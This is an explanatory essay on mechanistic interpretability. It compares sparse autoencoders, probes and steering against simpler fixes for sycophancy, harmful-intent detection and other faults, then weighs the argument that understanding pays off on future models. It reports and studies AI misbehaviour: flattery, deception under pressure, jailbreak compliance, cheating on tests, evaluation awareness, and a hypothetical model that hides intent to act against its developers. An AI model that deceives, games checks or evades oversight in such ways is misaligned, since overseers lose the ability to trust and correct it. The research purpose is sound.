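# The argument that mechanistic understanding pays off on future models rather than in today's fixes

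## What mechanistic interpretability studies and what counts as a fix

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computation. A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units whose connections change during training. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks that produce text. Developers design the training, but they do not write the procedures the network learns, and in almost all cases they do not understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from more than a dozen institutions, defines understanding how a network reaches its outputs as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

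Simpler methods that never look inside a model often fix today's faults as well as mechanistic interpretability does, or better, which raises the question of what the field adds. Many researchers reply that the value of an explanation comes later, on more capable models and on faults nobody has seen yet. To judge that reply, readers need to know what the field's tools do and what counts as fixing a fault.

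### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A model turns text into output in stages, computing a long list of numbers, called activations, at each one. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains activations with a toy model of three neurons (the network's units), which start at 0, 0 and 0 and average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the text is about cats. A real model has thousands of activations at each stage.

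Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one thing, but as Sharkey and colleagues recount, single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of thing. Networks instead represent concepts with combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something nameable, such as the topic "cat". Combinations let a network hold far more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and it is a large part of why activations are hard to interpret.

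A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo the crowding by splitting a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of them active at a time. One early success was a feature for "God" in a deliberately simple model of 512 neurons, but such features looked vaguer on closer study, and some responded to text with no religious content. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, describes a firmer example. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, whose project the company's interpretability team supervised, used SAEs to find features that tracked whether the model could recall facts about a named person or thing. When they turned these features up or down, the model invented answers where it would have said "I don't know", or declined questions it could easily have answered. This example is firmer because a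 feature's label is only a guess until somebody changes the feature and sees the model's behaviour change.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out a behaviour. In 2022 researchers published a circuit for one small grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Much of the computation happens in attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, the circuit contains more than two dozen heads and does not explain the network's other main type of component.

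With a probe, researchers choose a concept beforehand, collect a model's activations on texts that have it and texts that lack it, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier usually computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ a list of learned weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. A high score shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not whether the model has assembled it there or uses it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model with a detector for dog heads. The layers just before the detector pick out snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe on those layers will also find a "dog head" because the parts together predict the whole.

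The weights $w$ also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can push the activations along it while the model runs by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha\, w/\lVert w \rVert$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Researchers can also obtain one without a probe, by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, cites work from 2024 in which a single vector could increase or decrease how much a model agreed with its user.

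### Describing, explaining and fixing a model that flatters

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a good running example because they have studied it in many ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for a model's tendency to give users the answer they would like instead of the true or helpful one. Describing this behaviour, explaining its mechanism and fixing it are separate tasks, and succeeding at one does not ensure success at the others.

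A description of a behaviour covers when it occurs and how often. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers ran an automatic classifier over Claude's replies in about 38,000 conversations where people wanted personal advice. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, in 25% of those about relationships and in 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when they did not, and people pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. This method is black-box, meaning it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers suggest that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when it is under pressure and has heard only one side of a story. This hypothesis concerns training and circumstances, and does not describe the computation inside the model that produces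 the sycophancy.

Mechanistic explanation is a white-box method because it requires examining the model's internals. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a narrow form of sycophancy in which the model answers a factual question correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They used two small open models, Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, and trained probes throughout each network to distinguish conversations in which the model switched from those in which it kept its answer.

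The probes did well in many places. In Gemma-3's residual stream, the main channel that runs through all the layers, one of them reached 99.6% accuracy. Steering told the places apart. Genadi and colleagues pushed activations away from sycophancy at each kind of location and counted how many initially correct answers still flipped:

| Intervention | Gemma-3, % flipped | Llama 3.2, % flipped |
|---|---|---|
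| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The residual stream held an almost perfect signal of the fault but gave little control over it, as Olah's dog example would suggest. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers gave the most control. Genadi and colleagues then compared what the 32 heads with the best probe scores in Gemma-3 attend to with what the 32 worst do. The best heads concentrate on the late part of the dialogue, where the user expresses doubt and the model apologises, while the worst spread their attention over the whole exchange. The researchers propose that the best heads pass the user's doubt forward into the second answer and so crowd out the first.

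This explanation is partial. The team treats the attention patterns as correlations and does not trace the path from those heads to the final wording. In Llama 3.2, even a random push on the heads removed 9 of the 27 points, so some of the effect may come from disturbing them in any way. Still, the explanation identifies parts of the model, gives them a role and passes one test by intervention, none of which the conversation statistics could do.

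A fix is a change that measurably reduces an unwanted behaviour without unacceptable harm to the rest of the model. The steering counts as one, since the models flipped their answers less often and the accuracy of their first answers changed by less than three points in either model. How good a fix it is depends on how it compares with the baseline, the best simpler method for the same task. Steering clearly beat the written instruction on the questions in the table, but on a second set of exam questions the instruction did about as well for Llama 3.2 (58.3% of answers flipped, against 58.8% with steering). A written instruction is also a fairly weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out further training on better data, which is the first thing a company would try on its own product.

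To make Claude less sycophantic, Anthropic's researchers collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships around them. For each conversation, the model in training wrote two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each followed the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The researchers then tested the new models by having them take over partway through real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice, and the improvement extended to other subjects.

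That procedure didn't need activations, because training shifts the network's connections towards whatever earns better grades, wherever the fault is. The engineers have to know which situations bring out the flattery, which they can learn from a description, and what a good reply looks like, which is a matter of human judgement. They don't need to know which heads carry the user's doubt.

Anthropic's result is weaker evidence than the halved rate suggests, because much else changes between models and the researchers had no comparison model trained without the new data. They don't claim that the data caused the drop. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an older experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Researchers continued training Google's Flan-PaLM models, in four sizes, on artificial examples mixed with ordinary training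 data. Afterwards the models were less likely to repeat a user's opinion on questions without a correct answer, although the new examples contained no such questions. On simple sums, the larger models also became much less likely to endorse a user's mistake, but the smallest did not improve. Anthropic has reported a similar result for a more serious fault, harmful conduct by models acting on their own in test scenarios. Training on a small set of conversations about ethical dilemmas brought the rate to zero, even though the company did not know at the outset what was causing the failures.

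A correct explanation may therefore still yield a worse fix than better data does. Its defenders then claim a deferred payoff, meaning that the explanation will help with later models or problems even though it gives no better fix now. In the running example, a future model might flatter so subtly that neither people nor automatic graders could mark the bad replies, so the recipe above would have no grades to work from. If the same kind of heads carried deference in that model, a probe on them might still detect it. This is still a conjecture, and results from two small models cannot settle it.

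### The ambitious aim and the pragmatic aim

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a model they should try to understand. The ambitious aim is full reverse-engineering. Sharkey and colleagues break reverse-engineering into three steps: divide the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. They start with the network rather than a list of human concepts to search for because a network may solve a problem in a way nobody would think to look for. For example, one small model learned to do clock arithmetic, in which totals wrap round at a fixed number, using a Fourier transform (a decomposition into waves), and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

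The ambition also has a safety motive. Olah wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which concern every possible input and which no finite set of tests can establish. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to check them one by one, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the goal "to fully understand how neural networks work" and cites recent circuits with about half a dozen parts for behaviours roughly as complex as the Mary-and-John one. Researchers built the models containing these circuits from scratch to be easier to read, so the comparison favours the newer circuits a little. The essay also acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of success its author can think of. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence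 from Stanford, relies on a comparison with biology. It argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that biologists have not given up.

The pragmatic approach uses whatever knowledge or manipulation of a model's internals solves a measured problem. Google DeepMind's team asks researchers to pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones, and to first try the methods that take the least effort. The team also sorts methods by whether they use internals and whether they aim at understanding. Mechanistic interpretability does both. Steering a model away from a behaviour uses the internals without much understanding, while reading a model's written reasoning to find out why it misbehaved aims at understanding without using the internals. The pragmatic programme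 includes all of these, so its successes may not depend on explanation and aren't enough on their own to show that explanations are useful. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in the pragmatic style.

In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped for complete reverse-engineering. At the start of December, his team announced the change of course in a post and in Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and invited others to follow. Within days, the OpenAI researcher's essay defended the ambitious aim, partly by arguing that knowledge should outlast current models. One commenter on the essay called full human understanding of an AI system unattainable, but thought many of the ambitious lines of work were more likely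 to carry over to very different future systems. A later reply to the DeepMind team, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measured result, because in a programme that promises both, work on the measured result displaces work on understanding.

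## How far mechanistic explanations have failed to improve on simple fixes

Genadi and colleagues steered two small models away from sycophancy. Their method compared well with a written instruction but might have compared less well with further training. Most claims that interpretability has or hasn't helped similarly depend on the alternative it is compared with.

### What makes a comparison fair

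Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an August 2024 talk and a later post that people in the field should test their insights on tasks whose goals make no reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest. Finding the circuit for a behaviour doesn't qualify, because only an interpretability method could do it. He worries that an explanation can look convincing but explain nothing. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, persuaded many people until researchers ran the technique on an untrained network with random connections and got equally compelling pictures. An insight is less likely to be this kind of illusion if it lets someone do what nobody else can.

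Marks sorts demonstrations into three grades. In a fair fight, the rival methods get the same access and data as the interpretability method. If a technique for making a model honest uses the model's activations and some examples of honesty, the rivals should include telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning it on them (training it further on a small, targeted set). In a no-holds-barred contest, the rivals may do anything, including collecting data that the interpretability method never had. A demonstration in the wild has to solve a problem that people actually face. Marks asks his colleagues only for fair fights, even on toy problems, because he thinks they supply most of the evidence that an insight is real.

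His own example shows how hard it is to hold even this grade. A classifier is trained to read short biographies and decide whether each person is a nurse or a professor, but in the training examples every nurse is a woman and every professor a man, so it partly learns gender. Marks and his co-authors built SHIFT to remove this unwanted cue. The method finds the SAE features that most influence the classifier's accuracy, a person picks out those unrelated to profession, and the researchers switch these off. They can then train the classifier a little further. SHIFT needs no examples of male nurses or female professors, and the only other method the team could think of that worked without them was another interpretable design.

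*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post that re-examined the experiment on a 70-million-parameter model, describes the much simpler alternative of deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training.

| Classifier | Accuracy where gender and profession are unrelated, % |
|---|---|
| Trained on the biased biographies | 63 |
| SHIFT, 55 features switched off | 88.5 |
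| SHIFT, 55 features switched off, then further training | 93 |
| Only the 10 features closest to the input words switched off | 85.6 |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier reads layer 4 | 86.5 |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier reads layer 1 | 93.7 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93 |

Ten of SHIFT's 55 features are at the point where the network has only looked up each word, and those ten account for most of SHIFT's effect. The gender cue was in the vocabulary, so a method that could only recognise words would have passed the test. However, word deletion matches SHIFT only at layer 1, and does slightly worse at layer 4, the layer SHIFT's classifier read.

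Marks accepted the result and said that it lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still defends the idea behind it, since deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and most cues that worry safety researchers can't be removed by deleting a list of words. A sceptic can reply that anyone willing to put this effort into interpretability could gather balanced examples instead. Marks concedes that SHIFT would lose a comparison that allowed any method.

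### A failed prediction about harmful intent

In a March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a task closer to a real safety problem. They asked whether SAEs help detect harmful intent, meaning that a user wants the model to do something harmful, whether or not the model complies. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve more ambitious aims, they should already make something new possible, and they chose a task on which they expected SAEs to do better than other methods.

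They expected sparse probes to generalise better. An ordinary probe uses all the activations at a given point in the model, so it can rely on accidental patterns in the training data, such as a difference in punctuation between the harmful and harmless examples. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features. If those features represented things like danger or violence, the probe would be less able to rely on accidental patterns and should work better out-of-distribution, on prompts unlike those in its training set.

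The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions, and kept 3,850 prompts from other collections for the out-of-distribution test. They disguised harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to stop a model from refusing, such as a role-play in a coming-of-age show. They also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking how many words the text contained. The test prompts used jailbreaks and innocent modifications that were absent from the training set. All activations came from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

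The ordinary probe had an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the held-out ones. The best single SAE feature did not separate even the training prompts well. Probes on about twenty features separated them and also worked well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the held-out set, where the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of this gap.

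Part of the loss came from the SAE itself, which rebuilds the activations it splits up imperfectly. A probe on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the originals on the held-out set, but only about 0.002 lower on ordinary test prompts. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that made little difference until the data changed.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE may also have learned features for accidental patterns in the data just as well as features for the real signal, in which case a sparse probe would not favour the real signal. Marks argued that the experiment had tested a guess about what makes classifiers generalise, and that this guess could be wrong even if SAEs split activations perfectly. Nanda replied that a tool for finding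 a model's concepts ought to find one as important as harmful intent, and that a gap this wide suggests it did not. The two positions are compatible. The result is evidence against current SAEs as a practical tool, but much weaker evidence about whether a correct explanation would generalise.

The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research nine months before it announced its wider shift to a pragmatic approach. It cited this result and other groups' failures to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

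### Sparse probes and steering on wider benchmarks

Tests over many tasks are stronger evidence than a test on one, which may be unrepresentative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse probes with standard ones on a wide variety of datasets, concentrating on difficult conditions where a readable tool might be expected to help. According to Smith and colleagues, the sparse probes won only rarely, when many of the training labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. They did better on simple concepts for which the SAE happened to have one highly relevant feature. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call their later results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier, more hopeful write-up, and conclude that SAE probes do not consistently beat the baselines. Their conclusion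 agrees with the DeepMind result but isn't a fully independent confirmation, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects.

The best-known test of steering is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how well a method can make a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. To test a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tester picks a concept, such as cake, turns up the SAE feature for it while the model responds to an instruction, and has another language model grade the response. *AxBench* found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

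Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later argued in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated SAEs, because the results depend heavily on which feature the tester picks and how it is labelled. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the network. They also found evidence that allowing very few features to be active at a time, the constraint that is supposed to make SAEs readable, may not be crucial for steering with them.

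Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal, which seems right. The SAEs already contained the features that AxBench needed, so the earlier scores understated how well SAEs perform. Still, the SAE comes close to fine-tuning but does not beat it, and it needs supervision to do that well. This removes much of its appeal, since an SAE is meant to find features without supervision.

Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller switched off selected SAE features in Gemma 2 9B, which reduced the model's race and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognising demographic information in names. This is a precise fix, but they describe comparing only two ways of choosing the features, so the result can't settle whether fine-tuning would have done as well.

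### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs helped the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data, and fixing it made the comparison look worse for the SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers examined the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones and noticed that one of the strongest responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, since every harmful prompt was an instruction. A probe trained on that data could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected the formatting before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe that beat the SAEs was trained on data the SAEs had helped clean.

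Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly used a single SAE feature to discover that a grammar dataset was heavily mislabelled. But they also found a simpler way to get such results, which was to run an ordinary probe over a large body of general text and read the passages it scored highest. If a probe for harmful intent scores unrelated questions highest, the researcher has found the same flaw without an SAE.

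Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes did slightly better than linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology, because they could take each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which catches evidence spread through a long text. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a probe with its own attention mechanism, which learns which parts of the text to weight, does at least as well in general. That probe is a more elaborate classifier and doesn't rely on any explanation of the model.

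The remaining advantage of SAEs is convenience when a researcher has no hypothesis about a fault, because they can look through a list of labelled features for something odd. The DeepMind team expects SAEs to stay useful for this kind of exploration, although the feature it found this way was a property of the dataset, not of the model. A researcher who already has a hypothesis can usually train a classifier that does better than an SAE.

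### Ten known faults fixed by automated search

Probing and steering benchmarks only approximate the work of repairing a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested repair directly and on a larger scale. They gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included sycophancy, deception under pressure, invented claims and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents at a time worked for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing methods and training the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. They saw each other's scores and could use any technique, including steering, but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

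For each of the three to five benchmarks attached to a fault, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered,

$$c = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{original}}}{1 - s_{\text{original}}},$$

and combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so that a method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

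The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-scoring method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

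The fixes also worsened instruction following for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed the check because it had too few test questions to detect drops of this size.

This bears on interpretability through what the successful methods contained. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, 56% relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning and 28% on training with pairs of better and worse answers. Steering appeared in 24%, as an addition to training. For sycophancy the researchers also re-ran the search with some techniques forbidden:

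| What the agents could use against sycophancy | Best score, % |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5 |
| The same, plus imitation of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7 |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4 |

The winning recipe in the unrestricted search starts with a frozen copy of the model, pushes its activations away from the direction associated with sycophancy, and trains the original to imitate the steered copy. This is the study's clearest case of internals contributing to the best fix, but how much they contributed is uncertain, because the restricted search also ruled out several techniques unrelated to internals and each row is a single run. When Chen and colleagues varied the agents' working conditions on the same fault, scores ranged from 17.1% to 29.4%, and repeating one condition could move the score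 by more than the differences between conditions. The gap of about eight points that steering might explain is within that noise.

Even if the gain is real, the agents needed very little mechanistic explanation to achieve it. They needed a steering direction, but they didn't need to know how the model comes to flatter.

Published interpretability findings also shaped the training. On jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a "refusal direction", a single direction in the activations that earlier interpretability work had found to control whether a model refuses. The winning method for deception, which covered 82% of the distance to a perfect score, trained the model without steering. It used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, to teach the model to correct only the false one. The agents changed only the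 attention parts of the network because earlier research had located factual recall in the other main component, and they did not want to damage what the model knew.

The best human idea for deception restricted training to the same parts and drew on a published experiment on the same model. In that experiment, copying activations from a plain prompt into the processing of a pressured one raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The person who proposed the idea inferred that the model still held the right belief but that pressure kept it from expressing that belief, so training should target consistency instead of teaching facts. Nobody has measured how much any of this knowledge helped, since the researchers tried removing techniques only for sycophancy. Earlier explanations could plausibly have helped the agents avoid some unproductive approaches.

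Chen and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. They had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 repair it. The agent could only write training data, so it could not use the model's internals. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The same audit also guided the agent's search, so 65% is probably an overestimate. Even allowing for that, a few thousand well-chosen examples recovered most of what a full production process achieves on these faults.

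### What "no better fix today" covers

These results support a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. In nearly all the direct comparisons that a mechanistic method lost, the method used SAEs, whether for steering, classification or, in SHIFT, removing an unwanted cue. None of the comparisons tests a circuit, or any other step-by-step account of how a model produces a fault, against a simple fix. Circuits therefore have no demonstrated advantage here, but these comparisons didn't test for one.

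The simple method that outperforms a mechanistic one is sometimes also a white-box method. DeepMind's near-perfect detector of harmful intent reads activations, just as the SAE does. Marks counts such a probe as a non-interpretability baseline when its user only wants the classifier's output and learns nothing from the direction it has found. By that definition, reading a model's internals is already useful, but explaining them has yet to prove worth the extra effort.

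All these tests used faults that people could already describe and score, and this matters more than the choice of model. Marks expects interpretability to lose on such problems because, as he argues in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, standard machine learning handles whatever we can readily detect from behaviour. Simple fixes work well when somebody has described the fault broadly enough to train against. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise against a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model processes), the agents covered 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, and made the model worse on a third. If a fault is new, or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have nothing to optimise, and Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways their approach could fail.

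## The argument for a deferred payoff, premise by premise

Chen and colleagues' agents repaired faults that somebody had already described and scored. Defenders of mechanistic interpretability expect it to matter most for faults and models where nobody can do that. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The explanation is true, meaning that the model really does compute its output in the way described.
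2. The explanation, or the way researchers arrived at it, carries over to later models or problems.
3. On those later models or problems, the simpler methods fail or become much weaker.
4. Researchers could not do the work equally well by waiting until then.
5. Therefore, losing to simpler methods today does not show that the work lacks value.

If the premises are plausible, they are a reason not to dismiss the field just because SAEs lost some benchmarks. Deciding to spend years of researchers' time on it also requires judging how likely it is that all the premises are true and how large the later benefit would be.

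### Whether the explanation is true

A persuasive account of a model can be false, as the saliency maps showed, so defenders need a test that doesn't depend on how convincing the account looks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao favours substitution. To test the claim that a feature responds to a user's doubt, for example, a tester uses only that claim to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text, replaces the real activations with the predictions, and measures how much worse the model performs. To test a circuit, Gao's team sets every part of the model outside it to that part's average value over ordinary training text and checks whether the behaviour survives. Averaging only over examples of the task would make the test less strict, because those averages would still carry information about the task.

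An explanation that passes may still hold for only some inputs. A mathematician commenting on the essay asked whether researchers could cover all the relevant data with small sets, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no single explanation valid for all of them. In that case, "true" would always mean true of the inputs somebody examined, and an explanation might fail on a new problem even within the same model.

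The commenter who called full human understanding of an AI system unattainable also sees problems with a narrower aim. A capable model has absorbed more detail about the world than any person can hold, but a person could try to answer one question at a time, with as long as she likes to look things up. She would still have to show that no structure elsewhere in the model overturns her answer, so she would need the whole model again. She might settle for a good heuristic case instead of a proof, but that is hard too, because other parts of a network often compensate when researchers switch one off (self-repair), and some attention heads push against the answer that the rest of the circuit favours. The commenter also doubts that such a reduced aim still deserves to be called ambitious.

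Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" and defends the attempt as a big bet with a big payoff. Another commenter considers a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Gao and Google DeepMind, drops the assumption that a human has to understand the model. It proposes training an AI assistant on a task such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions while seeing only that list, so people can inspect what the answers are based on. Olah had noted in 2023 that people who use one AI system to audit another have to decide whether to trust the auditor. The short list helps a little because people can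 read it, but they can't see what the assistant left out.

The deferred-payoff argument survives the objection because it needs only a true explanation of a particular behaviour. Hidden structure is a bigger problem for researchers who want to show that a model has no fault than for those who want to show that it has one, since somebody who has found the computation behind a lie doesn't need to understand the rest of the network. Google DeepMind's team chose its goals with this in mind. In a companion to its December 2025 post, the team calls interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, and says it would rather collect evidence about a single suspicious action than try to prove a model aligned.

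### Whether it carries over

Olah's hope rests on an idea he calls universality, that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. If universality is mostly false, he argues, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". He compares this to cell biology, where researchers might study only a few important species if each species had completely different organelles. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. He also considers intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. He thought universality was likely to hold to at least some extent, so that each discovered feature would give researchers "a stable foothold" in future models.

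Gao expects lasting value for a different reason. He argues that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He compares a fix that nobody understands to repairing broken software by switching vaguely relevant settings until the problem goes away. Such knowledge can be useful even where Olah's hope fails. Suppose a developer knows that a certain training recipe reduces flattery because it stops a group of attention heads from passing the user's doubt into the second answer. If the next model handles doubt by some other mechanism, the explanation no longer describes it, but the developer can check for what the recipe depended on before trusting the recipe again. A developer who knows only that the recipe worked would learn of the failure when the flattery came back.

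In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objected that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain things after the fact and have shown little ability to predict with it. If that is still so, Gao's early warning remains an aspiration. Google DeepMind's team is also cautious about predicting what will last, and concedes that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well. It suggests favouring topics that have stayed relevant for years and across network designs, such as superposition. It does expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon. People who expect a radically different kind of AI have less reason to be excited about interpretability, but the team points out that the same is true of almost all experimental safety work.

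### Whether simple methods will fail

According to Marks's rule, ordinary training handles whatever people can readily detect from behaviour. This is why defenders of the argument expect mechanistic methods to lose to ordinary training today. The rule depends on developers having a supply of inputs and some way to score the model's outputs on them.

As far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed the extreme flattery in GPT-4o, for example, without analyzing any of the model's circuits. Christopher Potts recounts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that people noticed the problem in the model's answers, found the causes through informal analysis, and corrected it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts defends interpretability research, but he says he still has no success story in safety to point to.

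Marks describes two situations in which the ordinary recipe fails. In the first, overseers can't judge the outputs. If a coding model finds a way to cheat on its tests that is too subtle for reviewers to notice, they will reward it, although the model may well represent internally that it is cheating. In the second, developers can't collect the inputs that would separate good behaviour from bad. Suppose they train a classifier to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays, and all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all the others from a second. The classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and getting better data could mean moving sick people between hospitals. At the extreme, a model might behave well until it sees evidence, nearly impossible for testers to fake, that it has a real opportunity to act against its developers. Such a model would match an honest one on every test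 they can run and differ only in its computation.

Gao has similar cases in mind when he compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by making the program print a few values as it runs, but each run gives her only a few clues, which can mislead her. With a debugger she can examine the running program directly, and she often finds that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao's example is a model that may be scheming, whose outward behaviour fits more than one hypothesis. The comparison makes interpretability look a little easier than it is, because a debugger displays variables that a programmer has named, while researchers have to work out what a network's features mean.

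If Marks is right, interpretability losing to other methods on a visible fault is weak evidence about its future, because he would predict that loss whether or not interpretability will pay off later. The negative result in the harmful-intent experiment should lower confidence in SAEs more than a lost steering benchmark does, because Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to win and the out-of-distribution test is closer to the situations where Marks hopes interpretability will help.

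The argument also requires the explanation to keep working where the baselines fail. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that using an interpretability signal to correct a model gives the model an incentive to obscure that signal, which limits how useful any such method can become. The commenter thought deep understanding might be more robust, since researchers could see what was going wrong and fix the cause. That may be right, but it is a guess. Marks reminds his colleagues that when data or oversight is lacking, trying harder to improve it is often the simpler solution and one to try first.

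The premises are also in tension. Explanations are most likely to carry over to a model's close successors, but today's simple methods are also most likely to keep working on those models. More of the simple methods and more of the explanations would probably fail on a radically different system. The argument therefore depends on models that are similar enough for the knowledge to apply but different enough for ordinary tests or training to fail. Such models do seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an ordinary successor to earlier Claude models, but Anthropic's alignment tests stopped being informative for it because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested.

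The remaining premise is that interpretability research takes too long to leave until it is needed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants it to succeed before models reach "an overwhelming level of power". If researchers could catch up quickly at that point, much of the case for starting early would disappear.

### Three routes to a payoff

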